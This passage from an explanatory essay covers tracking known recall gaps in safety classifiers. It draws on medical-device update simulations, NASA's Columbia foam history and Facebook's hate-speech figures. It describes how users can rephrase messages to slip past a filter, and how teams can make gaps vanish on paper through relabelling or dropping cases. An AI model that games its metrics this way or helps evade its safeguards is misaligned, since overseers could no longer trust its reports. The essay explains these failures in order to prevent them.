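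*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the problem for diagnostic software. In one simulation, a manufacturer proposed updates that each lowered either sensitivity (the medical term for recall) or specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the software correctly clears) by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but the manufacturer alternated which measure it lowered, so both fell by 1.25 points after every two updates. In another simulation, the updates improved at first and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement.

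| Rule for approving an update | Final sensitivity, gradually worsening updates | Final sensitivity, updates that improve and decline in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each update only with the last approved version raised the share of missed patients from about 21% to 28.5% in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version prevented most of that loss, but in the second simulation it let the manufacturer undo much of the improvement from earlier updates. Requiring each update to be acceptable against every approved version, with stricter statistical limits, worked well in both simulations.

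In the running example, such a rule would compare version 5 with both version 3 and version 4, and version 5 would fail on self-harm because of the comparison with version 4. The simulations assumed that patients stayed much the same over time, which is a poor assumption for people trying to get around a filter. Feng and colleagues also found that their rules could not control errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates. They suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic rules in between.

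### When constant recall hides a growing risk

A fixed reference shows only changes in the classifier's performance. The decision to accept a miss also depends on assumptions about the product's users, the model behind the classifier and the other protections, and any of these can change while measured recall stays the same.

The same misses can do more harm when the model behind the classifier becomes more capable. Suppose a classifier in front of a chatbot misses 100 requests a month for help breaking into computer systems. If the chatbot gives useful help in 2% of these cases, the misses lead to two harmful answers. If the company switches to a chatbot that gives useful help in 40%, they lead to 40, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Similarly, OpenAI tolerated a remaining risk in ChatGPT agent partly because novices gained little from it in a test, but that reason applies only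 to the model OpenAI tested.

More traffic in the slice means more misses, even if recall stays at 60%. With 10,000 vape messages a month, the classifier misses 4,000. If the slang becomes fashionable and traffic rises to 30,000, it misses 12,000. The head of youth safety accepted 4,000 misses, and she would not see the increase from a recall percentage in a quarterly report.

**Users can learn to exploit the gap.** A seller whose message has a 40% chance of getting through can rephrase it and try again. If the attempts were independent, at least one of three would get through 78% of the time. Once sellers know which terms the classifier misses, they will use only those, and recall on their messages may drop close to zero while recall on the team's saved set of 150 messages would still be 60%.

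Losing another protection matters most when it was catching a large share of what the classifier missed. The moderators in the running example reach only 15% of the missed slang messages, so losing them would raise the number that nobody deals with from about 3,400 to 4,000 a month. If they reached 80%, losing them would raise it from 800 to 4,000. The department that cuts the moderators' budget may never have heard of the gap register, so the register needs to name the protection's owner, and that person needs to know that the decision to accept the gap relies on it.

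European drug regulators face a similar problem because a non-inferiority margin depends on the older drug still working as well as it did in the original trials. The European Medicines Agency warns in its draft that the margin may no longer be appropriate if the drug performs differently. NASA reassessed hazards when it changed a design or replaced a component, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no process that required it to do so after an anomaly. A company that reviews its known gaps only when it updates the classifier would likewise overlook every change in this list.

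### How a gap disappears on paper

A gap can also seem to shrink because the team measures it differently. The released version fails the 80% minimum on slang, with 90 of 150 messages caught, but there are several ways to make the failure disappear without catching any more messages:

- **Remove the cases.** If the team drops the slang messages as out of date, total recall rises from 90% to 95.3%.
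- **Change the labels.** If the company narrows its policy and 40 of the 60 missed messages no longer count as harmful, recall on slang becomes 90 of 110, or 82%.
- **Merge the slice with a larger one.** Together with the 750 messages outside slang and self-harm, the slang slice has a recall of 89%.

Each of these changes can have an honest reason, since slang goes out of use and policies are sometimes too broad. The team can guard against mistakes by calculating both the old and new figures for the first release after any change, and by recording which cases it removed and why.

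NASA's safety office made several such errors in one estimate. At the review after the October 2002 strike, it estimated a 99% probability that the same area would not shed foam again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the office had left out three earlier losses that NASA knew about. The office also treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to lose foam, although no one had ever seen the right one do so, and made no allowance for flights without usable pictures. The board counted seven losses in 72 flights with adequate images, or about 10%.

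NASA did not discover two of those seven losses until the board asked for a search of the old film. A count of a classifier's known misses has a similar gap, because it leaves out any misses among the unflagged messages that nobody samples.

A team can also close an entry after only cleaning up the damage. After the ramp loss in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and recorded the anomaly as resolved, without documenting any correction of the cause. A platform would do much the same if it removed every slang message that parents complained about and then marked the gap as closed.

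### Facebook's hate-speech figures

For several years, Facebook (now Meta) published a figure that made its hate speech detection look excellent. This "proactive rate" was the share of removed hate speech that the company had found before any user reported it. In 2021, the company reported a rate of about 97%.

Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed that year gave a very different impression. In one, staff estimated that Facebook might be acting on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech and about 0.6% of content that broke its rules on violence and incitement. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2021 that a senior engineer had estimated in 2019 that the figure for hate speech was about 2%, measured by views.

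Both sets of figures can be right, because they divide by different totals:

Proactive rate = removed posts that the company found first ÷ all removed posts

Share acted on = removed posts ÷ all posts that break the rule

Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts, and the company removes 388 that its software found and 12 that users reported. The proactive rate is 97%, but the company has removed only 4% of the hateful posts. The other 9,600 don't affect the proactive rate. If the company stopped reading user reports, it would remove 12 fewer posts and its proactive rate would rise to 100%. The Journal reported that Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints, which made its automated systems look more successful.

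The internal estimates also aren't quite the same as recall, because they count only removals. Facebook removed posts automatically only when its classifiers were very confident. It showed some other suspect posts to fewer people, and the estimates leave those out. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, responded to the reports by saying that prevalence was the better measure. He wrote that hate speech made up about 0.05% of views, down by almost half in three quarters. Prevalence measures how often users are likely to see hate speech, but it can be low simply because most people post about other things, so it doesn't show what share of hate speech the company catches.

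The gaps were worse in some languages and countries, which a single worldwide proactive rate would not have revealed. One internal report estimated that Facebook had acted on only 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan over 30 days. Haugen's complaint to the US securities regulator said that a lack of classifiers for Hindi and Bengali left much anti-Muslim content in India unflagged. Facebook said it had built classifiers for both languages.

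Facebook's case only partly fits Vaughan's idea. The estimates suggest slow improvement between 2019 and 2021, so this was a large, old gap and not a regression. Some employees clearly did not regard it as normal, since they measured it and wrote critical reports. But outsiders saw a figure that could stay at 97% however much hate speech the company missed.

These numbers describe classifiers from 2021 and are a poor guide to Meta's present ones. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would focus automated detection on illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and wait for user reports before acting on less severe ones. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct. In the terms of the running example, Meta withdrew a protection and changed the labels at the same time, so its later figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. It does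 not appear to have published a newer figure for the share of violating content it acts on to replace the leaked estimates.

### The case for tolerating old gaps

Still, a company need not block every release until it has closed its old gaps. As with the slang gap, blocking a release would keep the previous version in service with the same weakness, and users would go without the candidate's improvements.

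Strict rules also slow improvement in general. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the manufacturer's proposed updates improved quickly. Sensitivity averaged 0.753 over the whole run under the rule that compared each update with every approved version, and 0.771 under the rule that compared it with only the last one. The stricter rule reached almost the same sensitivity in the end but took longer to approve good updates.

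A team could also easily miss a warning about a new regression among constant warnings about known gaps. If a register lists 20 such gaps and the test system reports all of them at each of 12 releases, the team will see 240 warnings about known gaps.

NASA's experience gives this argument some support. Until October 2002, it logged every ramp loss it noticed as an anomaly, which required someone to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Over the years, the reasons for closing these anomalies became more casual, and by 1993 it was enough to note that the damage was within experience. Repeatedly reviewing the same problem may have taught people how to dismiss it.

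The argument for accepting a miss because the candidate classifier is no worse than the released one is strongest when the gap is minor, the candidate is better elsewhere and someone is working on a repair. It is much weaker for severe harms. If the released classifier misses most messages in which adults arrange to meet children, a candidate's being no worse is a reason to release it, but not a reason to keep the service running without another protection. The company has to make these two decisions separately.

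### Expiry dates, repair budgets and separate lists

Three practices could let a company release better versions of a classifier without forgetting its old recall gaps. Each can fail in an obvious way, and NASA experienced some form of each failure.

An expiry date forces someone to review an acceptance only if something happens when the date passes. After the strike in October 2002, NASA asked for an analysis of the cause by December 5. It launched one shuttle before that date, then moved the deadline to after Columbia's planned return. A company can reduce this risk by requiring a new measurement for every renewal and a signature from someone more senior than the last signer. If nobody renews the acceptance, the consequence should apply to the version in service, not the next release.

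A **repair budget** reserves a fixed share of engineers' time, perhaps one day in five, for old gaps. This helps with gaps that are never urgent enough to take priority over a new feature. But managers tend to take this time back before a deadline. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that schedule pressure at times seemed to have cut short work on the foam. Engineers may also pick the gaps that are easiest to close, so the company should judge the budget by how much harm it prevents, not by how many entries are closed.

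With separate tracking, new misses can block a release, while old ones go on their own list. The team then sees few warnings at release time, and most of them deserve attention. But there is a risk that nobody reads the list of old misses. NASA had classed the October 2002 strike as an "action" instead of an anomaly, so its rules did not require anyone to discuss it at the readiness review for Columbia's last flight, and it does not appear in the review documents. To avoid this, the team could always show the people who approve a release one line from the list of old misses, with the estimated number of accepted misses per month and the same estimate for the fixed reference.

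No published study appears to have tested whether any of these practices works in teams that build AI classifiers. The simulations by Feng and colleagues support comparing new versions with more than the last one, but they involved no real teams, deadlines or managers. NASA's history shows how such practices can fail, which is useful for designing them, but it includes no example of a team that used them successfully. A company that adopts them could collect some evidence by recording how many acceptances end in a repair, how many are renewed without a new measurement, and how many lapse without anyone noticing.
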